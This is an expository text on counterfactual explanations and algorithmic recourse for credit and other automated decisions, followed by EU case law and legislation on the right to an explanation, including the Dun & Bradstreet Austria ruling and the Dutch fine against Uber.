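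The more plausible explanations were somewhat less sparse in both tests, but that was not always a drawback. The cell data include both the mean and the largest radius of the nuclei in an image, and the prototype version tended to change related values like these together. An explanation that changed only one would be shorter but less believable.

Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, require a believable route to the counterfactual as well as a believable endpoint. Their example is a low-skilled mortgage applicant told to double her salary, which may be hard unless she first improves her skills. Their algorithm links every training example to others close to it and gives each link a weight, which is its length multiplied by a factor that grows where examples are rare. It leaves out impossible links, such as one that would make a person younger, and applicants can rule out others,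 such as getting divorced. It then finds the route with the lowest total weight to an example that the model puts in the desired class with enough confidence and that has enough similar examples around it. In a test on handwritten digits, the route from a 0 to an 8 passed smoothly through other zeros.

FACE always ends at a real example, so it could not have given a law student a grade average of −1.6. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) keeps FACE's idea of a route through likely inputs but judges which inputs are likely with a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of variables depend on one another. FACE's weakness is that there may be no acceptable route. *Simple Steps to Success* (2023) tested FACE with three kinds of model on credit card default data, and FACE found an answer in only 45% to 54% of cases.

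### Changing the model instead of the search

If a network's nearest counterfactuals are implausible, the cause may be what the network has learned. Altmeyer and colleagues therefore build the counterfactual search into training. In each round, they take some training examples, pick another class at random for each, and search for a counterfactual in that class. They then adjust the weights so that real members fit the class better than the counterfactuals do, which gradually makes the counterfactuals resemble real members. They also use unfinished counterfactuals that have barely moved from the original as adversarial examples, which should keep their old label.

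They compared this with ordinary training on nine datasets, and the counterfactuals came closer to real members of the target class on seven. The improvement was about 10% on three of the four real tabular datasets, with no detectable change on the fourth, which consists of US census data. The models also became much harder to fool with adversarial examples. However, on the credit card default data, the share of searches that reached the target class fell from 100% to 72%. Altmeyer and colleagues attribute such losses to the removal of easy but implausible answers, and expect longer searches to reverse some of the losses.

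Developers can also mark a feature such as age as fixed during training, to make the model rely on it less. On the credit card data, the measured influence of age dropped to zero, but the average counterfactual required changes 18% larger than before. These training methods don't help an outside auditor, who has to explain the model as it is.

### No guarantee of the smallest change

The 34.9 in the last student's explanation is the smallest change the search found, and a smaller one may exist. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews what has been proved about the problem. A computer can find the smallest change efficiently for a single linear formula like the bank's or a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of questions. For neural networks and combinations of many models, the problem is NP-hard.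 No algorithm can solve every case in a time that stays manageable as the model grows, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

Artelt and colleagues prove that, if P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can always find even a near-optimal counterfactual, which would be good enough for most purposes. No such algorithm can guarantee a value of Wachter's objective within a factor of 2^p(n) of the minimum, where n is the size of the model and p is any polynomial. This rules out even a guarantee that the value is at most a million times too high. The result holds for networks with a single hidden layer, for sums of decision trees, and for models that classify a case by its most similar examples. The proofs encode a logic puzzle in the model so that a good counterfactual would solve it. An algorithm that always found good counterfactuals would therefore solve every puzzle of that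 kind.

These results describe the worst case, and the smallest change may be much easier to find in models trained on real data. The proofs also assume yes-or-no features, so they do not cover exam scores or insulin levels, for which the question is largely open. Artelt and colleagues conclude that researchers should usually aim for good counterfactuals rather than the best one. They add that some kinds of model will be unsuitable where a decision requires the exact smallest change, which gives some unexpected support to Rudin's case for interpretable models.

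### Several answers at once

Ana had three counterfactuals for approval, and a neural network with twenty features may have thousands that are about equally near. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, present DiCE, which searches for a set of k counterfactuals c₁, …, cₖ together by minimising

(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

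The first term measures how far the outputs are from the desired class y. Unlike Wachter's squared gap, it falls to zero once an output is safely past the decision boundary, so it doesn't push the search toward larger changes than necessary. The second term is the average distance from the original.

The last term rewards differences among the counterfactuals. det(K) is the determinant of a table K whose entry for each pair is 1 / (1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)). For two counterfactuals a distance D apart, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + D)². It is 0 if they are identical and 0.75 if D is 1, and it approaches 1 as they move apart. After the search, DiCE undoes small changes one at a time for as long as the new class holds, which makes the counterfactuals sparser.

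On four datasets, DiCE nearly always returned as many different, valid counterfactuals as Mothilal and colleagues requested, up to ten. Restarting a simpler search from random points often gave duplicates. DiCE's counterfactuals were farther from the original, which is unavoidable if they are to differ from one another. In *Simple Steps to Success*, DiCE found an answer in at least 99% of the credit card cases, but at an average distance of 20 to 35, compared with 4 to 6 for FACE. FACE's average can only include the cases it solved, which may have been easier. DiCE remains a standard point of comparison, for example in *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026).

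DiCE can return strange counterfactuals. One network predicted that a single 22-year-old woman with a high school diploma and a service job earned $50,000 or less. Of her four counterfactuals, one made her a self-employed 34-year-old with a doctorate, and another made her a 65-year-old married man with a master's degree. These changes are useless as advice, but they reveal what the network had learned from census data. In another case, a network trained on data about COMPAS predicted that a black woman would reoffend, and one of her counterfactuals changed only her race.

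### Five kinds of counterfactual

DiCE's answers differ in content, but they are all the same kind of claim. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) prove that no method can have all nine of the properties one might want. The compatible combinations lead to five types of counterfactual. Their example is a model that chooses an outing for a friend. It picks the beach on any hot day. It picks the mountains if the day is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and the friend likes skiing, and the cinema otherwise.

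| Type | Claim | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global necessary | No case without these values gets this output | "Hot", for the beach |
| Local necessary | Any change to these values alone alters this case's output | "Mild", for a climber on a mild day |
| Global sufficient | No case with these values gets this output | "Hot", against the mountains |
| Local sufficient, sceptical | The same, using only values that are new to this case | "Hot", for a climber on a mild day |
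| Local sufficient, credulous | These new values alter this case's output if the rest stays the same | "Skiing", for a reader on a freezing day |

Wachter's method and nearly all others produce the credulous type, which gives the weakest guarantee. A reader who skied would go to the mountains on a freezing day but to the cinema on a mild one. An income of €45,000 is also a credulous answer for Ana, because someone with that income, two missed payments and two years in the job would score only 5.

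Amgoud and Cooper think that people would prefer necessary reasons, which are shorter and fewer, but they did not test this. Such reasons do not always exist. The reader on a freezing day has no local necessary reason, because changing only the weather to mild, or only the preference to climbing, would still give the cinema. They prove that no method can always give an answer, cite only values that the case already has, and guarantee that any change to those values alone will alter the output. The credulous type always has an answer, but it usually has a great many, so someone has to choose among them.

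### Who chooses

The developer makes much of the choice before an applicant sees anything, by picking the distance, the value of λ and the number of restarts. Each of these can change which counterfactual comes out nearest. Wachter and colleagues say that the choice should depend on the person's circumstances and on which features can change, but they leave the details to later work. DiCE and FACE let users set their own limits, such as a maximum income or a job they will not leave. Mothilal and colleagues also point out that a long list may be tiring to choose from. They found that a simple program given two counterfactuals could imitate a model fairly well near the original input, but this doesn't show whether two are enough for a person.

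Altmeyer and colleagues warn that the company that owns the model could, in its own interest, steer explanations towards features that some groups find harder to change, such as education. Developers can also hide the effect of race without meaning to. They commonly hold race fixed so that the advice will be usable, since nobody can act on "if you were white". For the third law student, the search with race held at 1 would presumably have produced a larger rise in the exam score. Wachter and colleagues kept the result that changed race because it was closer to the student's actual data. Had they reported the result with race fixed, the student would have received a true explanation and more practical advice, but no sign that race had affected the prediction.

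## The applicant who follows the advice

Suppose the bank's letter gives Ana her three counterfactuals for approval: an income of €45,000, no missed payment, or five years in the job. All three are true, but they work badly as instructions. She can't undo the missed payment. If she moves to a new job that pays €45,000, her years in the job fall to zero and she scores 9 − 3 + 0 = 6, which only gets her application to a reviewer. If she stays for two more years and her pay rises to €35,000, she scores 7 − 3 + 4 = 8 and gets the loan, but the letter doesn't mention that route.

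Algorithmic recourse means the actions a person could take to get a better decision from a model. "We would have approved you on €45,000" explains a refusal, but *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) treats advice on how to improve the applicant's chances as a separate problem.

### Searching only permitted actions

The search that Wachter and colleagues designed will change any feature, including a person's age, unless someone tells it not to. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, search only among changes that the person could make. They call a feature actionable if the person can alter it. Some features are immutable, and others can change in only one direction, since people can gain a doctorate but not lose one. The method looks for the cheapest permitted action:

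min cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

Here x is the person's features, a is the list of changes to them, and A(x) is the set of actions open to that person. The condition f(x + a) = +1 means that the model's output for the changed features is approval.

For linear models like the bank's formula, this becomes an integer program, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. For each actionable feature, the developer lists the permitted changes, such as one credit card fewer or two fewer, and gives each a difficulty score. Every entry becomes an unknown that is 1 if the person makes that change and 0 otherwise. At most one entry per feature can be 1, and the chosen changes, multiplied by the model's weights, must add at least the points that the person lacks. Standard software then finds the combination with the lowest total difficulty, which took under a tenth of a second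 in the experiments.

If no combination works, the software proves it, whereas Wachter's search can only fail to find one. The proof depends on the lists, though, so a developer who lets income rise from $50,000 to $1 million will find recourse for people who have none in practice. Ustun and colleagues run the program repeatedly, each time ruling out the combinations of features already used, to produce a "flipset", a list of alternative actions that a lender could send to the applicant.

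To audit a whole model, "Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification" measures the difficulty of an action as the largest shift it requires in any one feature, in percentiles of the population. A difficulty of 0.25 means the person must move at least one feature by 25 percentiles. This makes income and debt comparable, but it assumes that equal shifts are equally hard.

In their first experiment, Ustun and colleagues used data on 30,000 credit card customers to train several models to predict default, with an increasingly heavy penalty for relying on many features, a routine way to simplify a model. The penalty had little effect on accuracy. But the heavily penalised models had dropped features that people could change, so some customers had no recourse, and the median cost of recourse for the rest rose from 0.20 to 0.39. The feature that blocked recourse recorded whether someone had ever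 defaulted on a loan. Ustun and colleagues suggest replacing it with one for recent defaults. Ana's bank could similarly count only the payments missed in the past two years.

### When one change brings others

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, object that permitted changes can still be bad advice if the method treats features as independent. In their example, a lender approves anyone for whom

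salary + 5 × savings ≥ $225,000

An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. Two counterfactuals would close the gap: a salary of $100,000, or savings of $30,000. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so a raise would also increase their savings.

Working out what a raise would do takes a structural causal model. This one has an equation for savings, savings = 0.3 × salary + U, where U stands for all the unobserved causes of a person's savings. The calculation has three steps:

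1. Infer the unobserved causes. Since 25,000 = 0.3 × 75,000 + U, this applicant's U is 2,500.
2. Intervene. Set the salary to $85,000 and leave the equation for savings as it is.
3. Predict. Savings become 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000, and the total is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000, which is just enough.

A raise of $10,000 is enough, rather than the $25,000 given in the counterfactual. Each extra dollar of salary adds 1 to the total directly and 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 through savings, or 2.5 altogether, and 25,000 / 2.5 = 10,000. The counterfactual figure is higher because it holds savings at $25,000, as if the applicant would save none of the raise.

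The comparison with the other counterfactual, $5,000 more in savings, is less clear. Karimi and colleagues treat it as the nearest counterfactual but a change about twice as large as the raise, because they divide each change by the feature's range in their data, and savings vary much less than salaries. Measured in plain dollars, it is half the size of the raise, and their own method would recommend it too. They prove that, when the causal model is known, the smallest effective intervention is never larger than a workable action copied from a counterfactual. This is unsurprising because their search includes the copied action among its options.

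Ignoring causes can also produce advice that fails. If rice farmers follow a model's advice to plant at a higher altitude, their crops will also be in lower temperatures, so the predicted yield may not improve. Karimi and colleagues show that copying a counterfactual is generally certain to work only if the changed features don't affect any others. They also distinguish features that people can change directly from those, such as a credit score, that they can change only through their causes.

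For a 32-year-old man in the German credit data, the advice from an ordinary counterfactual was to wait six years. The advice from the causal method was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which would also shorten the loan by two months. For 50 refused people, following the ordinary advice took 39% more effort on average with one kind of model and 65% more with another. These differences depend on the causal equations, which the researchers fitted to the same data, being correct.

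Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true equations for loan applicants. They reply that ordinary counterfactual advice also makes a causal assumption, that the features do not affect one another, and that this assumption is usually false. A follow-up, *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020), takes a probabilistic approach to the problem of unknown equations.

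The advice may fail even if the equations are correct. The calculation above infers a U of 2,500 today and reuses it for the future, but next year the applicant may have a child or a large dentist's bill. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, criticise existing methods for assuming that such unobserved causes stay the same when a person reapplies. Their framework lets some of these causes persist and resamples others. It can use records of the same people before and after they act to estimate how strongly the two situations are linked.

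### What the advice takes for granted

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) lists four assumptions behind advice like that in Ana's letter. One is that a change in a feature corresponds to a clear action. "Increase your income" could mean a new job, a raise or longer hours, which take different amounts of time and have different side effects. A causal model can represent some of this, but Karimi and colleagues leave actions that alter several features at once, such as changing jobs, to later work.

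Lenders also assume that they can work out from their training data how hard one change is compared with another. One lender's data might equate $5,000 of income with a year in the job, while a competitor's might equate $10,000 with it, although the applicant faces the same difficulties at both. The lender could ask applicants which changes they would find hard, but Barocas and colleagues doubt that people can spell out all the constraints that matter.

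The advice also ignores the rest of the applicant's life. Someone who wants a new job for its health insurance is unlikely to turn it down because a lender recommended more years in their current one. A lender that knew about the applicant's health, family and plans could give better advice, but it would have to invade the applicant's privacy to learn these things. Barocas and colleagues call this the autonomy paradox. Offering many alternatives or an interactive tool leaves the choice to the applicant, but outsiders who gathered enough of the results could reconstruct a model that the lender wants to keep secret.

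The remaining assumptions are that the model stays the same, that every step in the recommended direction improves the applicant's chances, and that there are only two outcomes. A model might give higher scores to people with two to four years in a job than to those with five or more, so an applicant who waited too long would have a worse chance. Developers can rule this out by constraining the model during training. Loans also have more than two outcomes because they come at different interest rates. A lender that explains how to qualify for a loan has to pick a rate, and could pick the one that earns it the most.

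Barocas and colleagues want lenders to disclose at least how they generate their explanations. They also suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's best interests, like the duty a lawyer owes a client. To deal with models that change, Wachter and colleagues had already proposed treating a counterfactual as a promise, so that applicants who make the recommended changes get the loan even if the current model would reject them.

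### Advice that expires

Lenders retrain their models regularly, and Ana may need years to follow the advice. In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) trained a model on one set of data and generated recourse for everyone it refused. They then trained the same kind of model on a second set and checked whether it would accept the people who had followed the advice.

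The share of advice that failed ranged from 0% to 100%. With bail records from 1978 and 1980, 98% of the recourse from Wachter's method failed for a logistic regression, a simple linear model, but only 0.1% failed for a large neural network. Both kinds of model were at least 94% accurate in both years, so accuracy did not indicate how much of the recourse would fail. Causal recourse was no safer, since on the German credit data, where the second set only corrected errors in the first, 96% of it failed for one kind of model and none for another.

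The advice can fail partly because the search for the smallest change stops as soon as it crosses the decision boundary. An income of €45,000 gives Ana exactly 8 points, so any tightening of the formula would undo her effort. Rawal and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that recommendations requiring smaller changes are more likely to fail. If a linear model's boundary moves by a distance δ without tilting, they put the share that fails at 1 − e^(−ρδ), where 1/ρ is the average distance by which the recommended inputs clear the old boundary. A shift equal to that average would make 63% of the recommendations fail.

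Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, therefore look for advice that would survive the worst of a set of plausible updates. Their method, ROAR, solves

min over x″, max over δ ∈ Δ: ℓ(f_(w+δ)(x″), 1) + λ × c(x, x″)

Here w is the model's current weights, Δ is the set of small changes that retraining might make to them, ℓ measures how far the updated model is from approving the new input x″, and c measures how hard it is for the applicant to reach x″. The algorithm alternates between finding the change in weights that most damages the current advice and adjusting the advice to withstand it. For example, retraining might lower the bank's weight on income from 2 to 1.8. Ana would then score 8.1 − 3 + 2 = 7.1 with an income of €45,000, so the robust advice is to aim for €50,000, which would give her 9 − 3 + 2 = 8.

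Upadhyay and colleagues compared the methods on three pairs of datasets. The results below for logistic regression show the share of advice that still worked after retraining, with the advice's average cost in brackets.

| Second dataset | Wachter's method | Ustun's method | ROAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German credit, with errors corrected | 54% (1.02) | 53% (0.85) | 94% (3.13) |
| Small-business loans, from a different period | 31% (3.57) | 16% (1.50) | 98% (3.14) |
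| Students, from a different school | 29% (8.37) | 43% (5.29) | 67% (10.88) |

Robust advice usually requires more of the applicant, and a third of it still failed for the students. A binding promise would instead require the lender to make some loans that its new model rates as too risky. Applicants may also fall slightly short of what they were told to do. If Ana reached only €44,000, for instance, she would score 7.8 and her application would go to the reviewer. *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) lists robustness to such near misses as a separate aim.

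More recent work considers what happens when many people follow the advice. If a lender can make only 100 loans and 300 applicants reach the old passing score, it has to raise the score, and some will have made the effort for nothing. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) proposes choosing both who receives a recommendation and what score they should aim for. In experiments on synthetic and real data, setting a personal target for each applicant made the advice more reliable, but following it took more effort. A common target generally balanced reliability and effort better, unless the advice had to be highly reliable.

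Applicants who act on advice also change the data on which the lender trains its next model. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) calls advice "performatively valid" if it still works under the best model for the changed data. Its example is a hiring model that has learned to favour people with a master's degree in software engineering or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If rejected applicants started posting trivial code there, activity would be a weaker sign of skill, and a retrained model would presumably give it less weight.

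### A better score or a better borrower

The salary example has an equation for savings but none for repayment. This kind of causal recourse predicts how an action changes the applicant's features and the model's decision, but not whether it makes the applicant more likely to repay. Karimi and colleagues mention borrowing from family as a way to increase a bank balance. That would satisfy the lender's formula but leave the applicant with another debt.

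Ustun and colleagues warn that such advice can harm the person who follows it. If the model correctly predicts that someone would default, an action that gets them approved without improving their ability to repay leaves them with a loan they cannot afford. One of their flipsets, for a 28-year-old, included going from having no payments 60 to 89 days late to having one. The model had evidently learned a pattern in the data that makes no sense as advice.

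Lenders worry about gaming, in which applicants change features without changing what those features are meant to indicate. Barocas and colleagues see it as another case of features not corresponding to actions, because the applicant raises a feature in a way the lender didn't have in mind. According to Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) applies this to recourse. As people optimise their scores, the model becomes less accurate, the lender has to redesign it, and earlier advice stops working. The paper criticises existing methods for typically aiming only to change the prediction, and it also models how actions change the true outcome.

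Ustun and colleagues suggest a simpler filter, which lists every action that would win approval and keeps those that would probably also improve repayment. They also propose measuring the temptation to game a model by comparing the easiest action that changes only real causes of creditworthiness with the easiest one that can also change features such as social media presence. Both ideas require knowing which features are causes. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* includes improvement-focused causal recourse among the methods it compares.

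However, requiring improvement is not always fair to the applicant, because a model also refuses some people who would have repaid. They need only a better score, and advice that required them to actually improve their finances would make them do extra work because of the model's mistake.

### Unequal costs

A model can refuse two groups at the same rate and still require one of them to change much more to be approved. In their second experiment, Ustun and colleagues used data on 150,000 people to predict financial distress. They trained one model on people of all ages and another without anyone under 35, to imitate the shortage of young adults in real credit records. Each model approved 10% of people. To be approved, the median young adult had to move some feature by 14 percentiles under the first model and by 66 under the second. The difference between the models was smaller for other age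 groups.

Their third experiment, on 1,000 German loan applicants, found that recourse can be harder for one gender than the other even when the model does not use gender. They compared people with the same actual outcome and similar predicted risk, so the differences did not simply reflect one group being riskier. Other features could be the cause, since two people can be equally far from approval while only one has an easy way to get there.

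*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) surveys measures that compare groups both by the effort recourse takes and by access to it. A lender needs to check both, because average effort is calculated only for people who have some recourse. A model that left the worst-off members of a group with none could therefore appear to treat that group well.

Both measures also depend on whose circumstances the developer uses to judge how hard a change is. A 20-percentile rise in income is likely to be harder for a single parent than for someone who can work longer hours, but the audit treats it as equally hard for both. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) studies how accounting for individual limits and preferences in recourse affects fairness. The study simulated the preferences because it had no feedback from real users.

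### Tests on real applicants

Barocas and colleagues called in 2019 for research on what people do when they receive such explanations, including long-term records of those who eventually succeed. There still appears to be no published field trial in which a lender gave algorithmic recourse to refused applicants and followed what they did. The experiments on retraining changed applicants' data on a computer and assumed they had followed the advice perfectly. Plečko and colleagues' methods could learn from before-and-after records, but these would have to come from people who really reapplied.

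The closest substitutes are studies of imagined refusals. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a study that gave Japanese participants a personalised loan-rejection scenario and asked each to rate five recommendations. The original materials were not available, so the paper uses a similar task built from the German credit data, with 200 recommendations for 39 refused applicants and AI models in place of the participants. One model, GPT-5 mini, tended to give higher ratings of willingness to follow recommendations that required smaller changes, but the correlation was only 0.50.

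## A refused phone contract: what European law requires of an explanation

Advice on how to get a loan in future is little use to someone who thinks a refusal was a mistake. A woman known in court papers as CK was in this position after an Austrian mobile phone operator refused her a €10-a-month contract. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by a specialist company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rated her as not creditworthy. Her attempt to find out why led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a ruling by the European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice, on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data.

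CK first went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell her how it had used her data. The company appealed, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything beyond what she already had, which was a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this information did not let her understand how the company had arrived at the score. The decision became final, but the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce it, rejected her application on the ground that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although the company had told her nothing more since the decision.

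She challenged the city before Vienna's Administrative Court, which had to decide what the company should hand over. The court's expert said it should disclose the data about CK that went into the score (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earn the same value. For Ana, this would mean her application, the bank's formula, and her 6 points for income, −3 for the missed payment and 2 for years in the job. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the company's account.

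She had good reason to check it. The score that Dun & Bradstreet disclosed to her showed very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal had rated her unable to pay €10 a month. If the Vienna court was right about this, the explanation was not faithful to that assessment. In February 2022 the court asked the Court of Justice how much the GDPR entitled her to know.

### Did the GDPR contain a right to explanation?

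Lawyers had been arguing for years about whether the GDPR requires an explanation, because the text is ambiguous. Article 22 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The article does not list an explanation among these safeguards. Recital 71, in the preamble, does, but recitals only guide the interpretation of the articles and do not create duties of their own. Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, but does not use the word "explanation".

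Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation of an individual decision. They read Article 15 as requiring a general account of how a system works, which a company could write before deciding anyone's case. They proposed counterfactual explanations, which companies could offer voluntarily without disclosing their models.

Others interpret Article 15 more broadly. Shortly before the EU adopted its AI Act, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, judged that views had shifted towards a right to explanation. It cited an opinion by Priit Pikamäe, an Advocate General advising the Court of Justice, that people should receive both a sufficiently detailed account of the method and the reasons for a particular result.

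That opinion concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. In its December 2023 ruling in the case, the Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with someone, according to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about*. Otherwise, a scoring company could reply that it had decided nothing, and the lender could reply that it did not know how the score worked. The ruling did not determine how much the scoring company had to disclose, so the Vienna court did not withdraw its questions to the Court of Justice.

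### What the Court required

The Court of Justice started with the wording of Article 15, where the term for "meaningful" varies in sense between the EU's languages. The Dutch version uses a word for "useful", the Romanian one a word for "relevant", and the German and English words can mean either intelligible or of some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to be relevant as well as understandable. It also pointed to Article 12, which requires companies to communicate in a concise and accessible form.

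The Court settled the dispute by considering the purpose of the right. Someone who does not understand the reasons for a decision cannot effectively contest it, so Article 22's right to contest would be incomplete without an explanation. The Court concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. It found this right in Article 15 and used the recital to interpret it, though Wachter and colleagues were correct that Article 22 does not mention an explanation.

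The explanation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The words "actually applied" come close to legally requiring faithfulness. If the Vienna court confirms that CK was shown one result while the operator received another, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain the difference. Even a clear account of equal weighting would be inadequate if the real assessment worked differently.

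A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough either, because neither is concise and intelligible. The expert's list was therefore the wrong kind of answer for CK, although parts of it could still support a readable one. The Court did not rule out formulas that are simple enough to follow. A student would learn nothing from the 941 weights of the law school network, but Ana could use her bank's formula with a pencil, which is a practical advantage of the interpretable models that Rudin recommends.

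The Court's most important remark for counterfactual explanations was that the Vienna court "could" find it sufficiently transparent to tell CK "the extent to which a variation in the personal data" would have changed the result. "We would have approved you on an income of €45,000" fits this description well. A table showing how many points each extra €10,000 earns might fit it too, especially if it included the passing score. The Court's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), also says only that such information "could" be appropriate. The judges did not require counterfactuals or name any method for producing explanations.

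The judges also did not adopt the expert's idea that CK must be able to verify the company's explanation herself. The opening words of Article 15 give everyone access to the personal data a company holds on them, so she can check hers for mistakes. It is harder for her to establish whether the company has described its procedure truthfully. The Court of Justice only interprets EU law, so it sent the case back to Vienna for a decision.

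### A formula that the company wants to keep secret

Dun & Bradstreet's main defence had been trade secrecy. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known in its field, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect. A scoring formula could easily meet all three conditions. Austrian law, as a rule, denied people access to their data if access would compromise a company's trade secret.

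The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides whether the person may see all of it or only part. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the list of scores the expert wanted for comparison. In CK's case, a judge could compare the secret formula with the company's plain-language account without showing CK the formula.

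This procedure partly makes up for the difficulty of checking a counterfactual explanation. A company can produce one without revealing its formula, and a single answer reveals little about it, so trade secrecy is a poor reason for refusing. But the less the company reveals, the less the recipient can check. If Dun & Bradstreet told CK that she would have passed with a different address, she would have to take its word for it. An authority with access to the model could change the address and see whether she passed.

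In an earlier case brought by Uber drivers, a Dutch court found that trade secrecy does not justify withholding information relevant to explaining algorithmic decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The Court of Justice's later ruling is less absolute, because it leaves the balance between trade secrecy and explanation to be decided in each case.

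### Drivers whom software locked out

The largest penalty so far in this area also concerns Uber. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 over events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software had temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud, and temporarily or permanently deactivated those of drivers with low customer ratings, so they could not earn money through Uber while locked out. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French data protection authority, traces the case to a complaint that a human rights association made in 2020 for more than 170 drivers.

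According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the Dutch authority found that Uber had made automated decisions prohibited by Article 22 and had not sufficiently informed drivers about them, contrary to Article 13. Article 13 covers what a company must tell people when it collects their data, before it has decided anything about them. Without this information, drivers may not know that software can deactivate their accounts, and so have no reason to ask how it does so. Article 13 contains the same phrase about the logic involved as Article 15, and the Court of Justice reads the two articles together.

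The Board's summary does not divide the fine between the two violations, but an earlier fine gives a rough idea of how much was for the failure to inform. In December 2023, the Dutch authority fined Uber €10 million for failing to inform drivers, in proceedings that began with the same complaint. Most of the new fine was therefore probably for the automated decisions.

Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. The Board reports that the violations have stopped. Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* reports Uber's position that people reviewed every permanent deactivation and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. Human review would matter legally because Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. In the 2023 case, however, the Amsterdam court found Uber's human reviews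 merely symbolic. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reported that the fine would be the second largest under the GDPR.

### Three rights to an explanation

Two other EU laws now provide such a right alongside the GDPR. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) sets rules for consumer credit, which member states must write into national law. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds a right for people affected by certain "high-risk" systems. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives the current text of that right.

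| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer credit directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
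| Who must explain | The controller, which determines how the data are processed | The lender | The deployer, which uses the system |
| What they must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision | The system's role in the decision-making procedure, and the main elements of the decision |

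These rules differ most in how they treat human involvement. Ana's bank automatically refuses anyone who scores below 6, so the GDPR clearly covers her. If another applicant scores 7 and a reviewer refuses him, the bank could argue that a person made the decision, unless the reviewer merely confirmed what the score suggested. This argument would fail under the directive, which applies as soon as the assessment involves automated processing. Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of an AI system's output.

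The directive gives borrowers the most protection. Under Article 18, *Obligation to assess the creditworthiness of the consumer* (2023), a consumer can ask for a clear explanation, express a view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant without delay and, if the assessment was automated, inform them of their right to human assessment and how to contest the decision. The lender may not use data from social networks or the sensitive categories of data that the GDPR protects, such as ethnic origin and health.

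It would cover ordinary consumer loans of up to €100,000, such as Ana's, and many "buy now, pay later" schemes, but not mortgages. It might not have helped CK, because Recital 24 excludes contracts for continuing services, such as insurance, that the customer pays for in instalments while receiving them. A plain phone contract looks much the same.

Article 86 also fits CK's case awkwardly, because it places the duty to explain on a deployer who takes a decision based on a system's output. Dun & Bradstreet ran the scoring system but the phone operator refused the contract, so each could argue that the other should explain. In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice closed this gap under the GDPR by treating the score itself as a decision. It is unclear whether courts will read the AI Act the same way.

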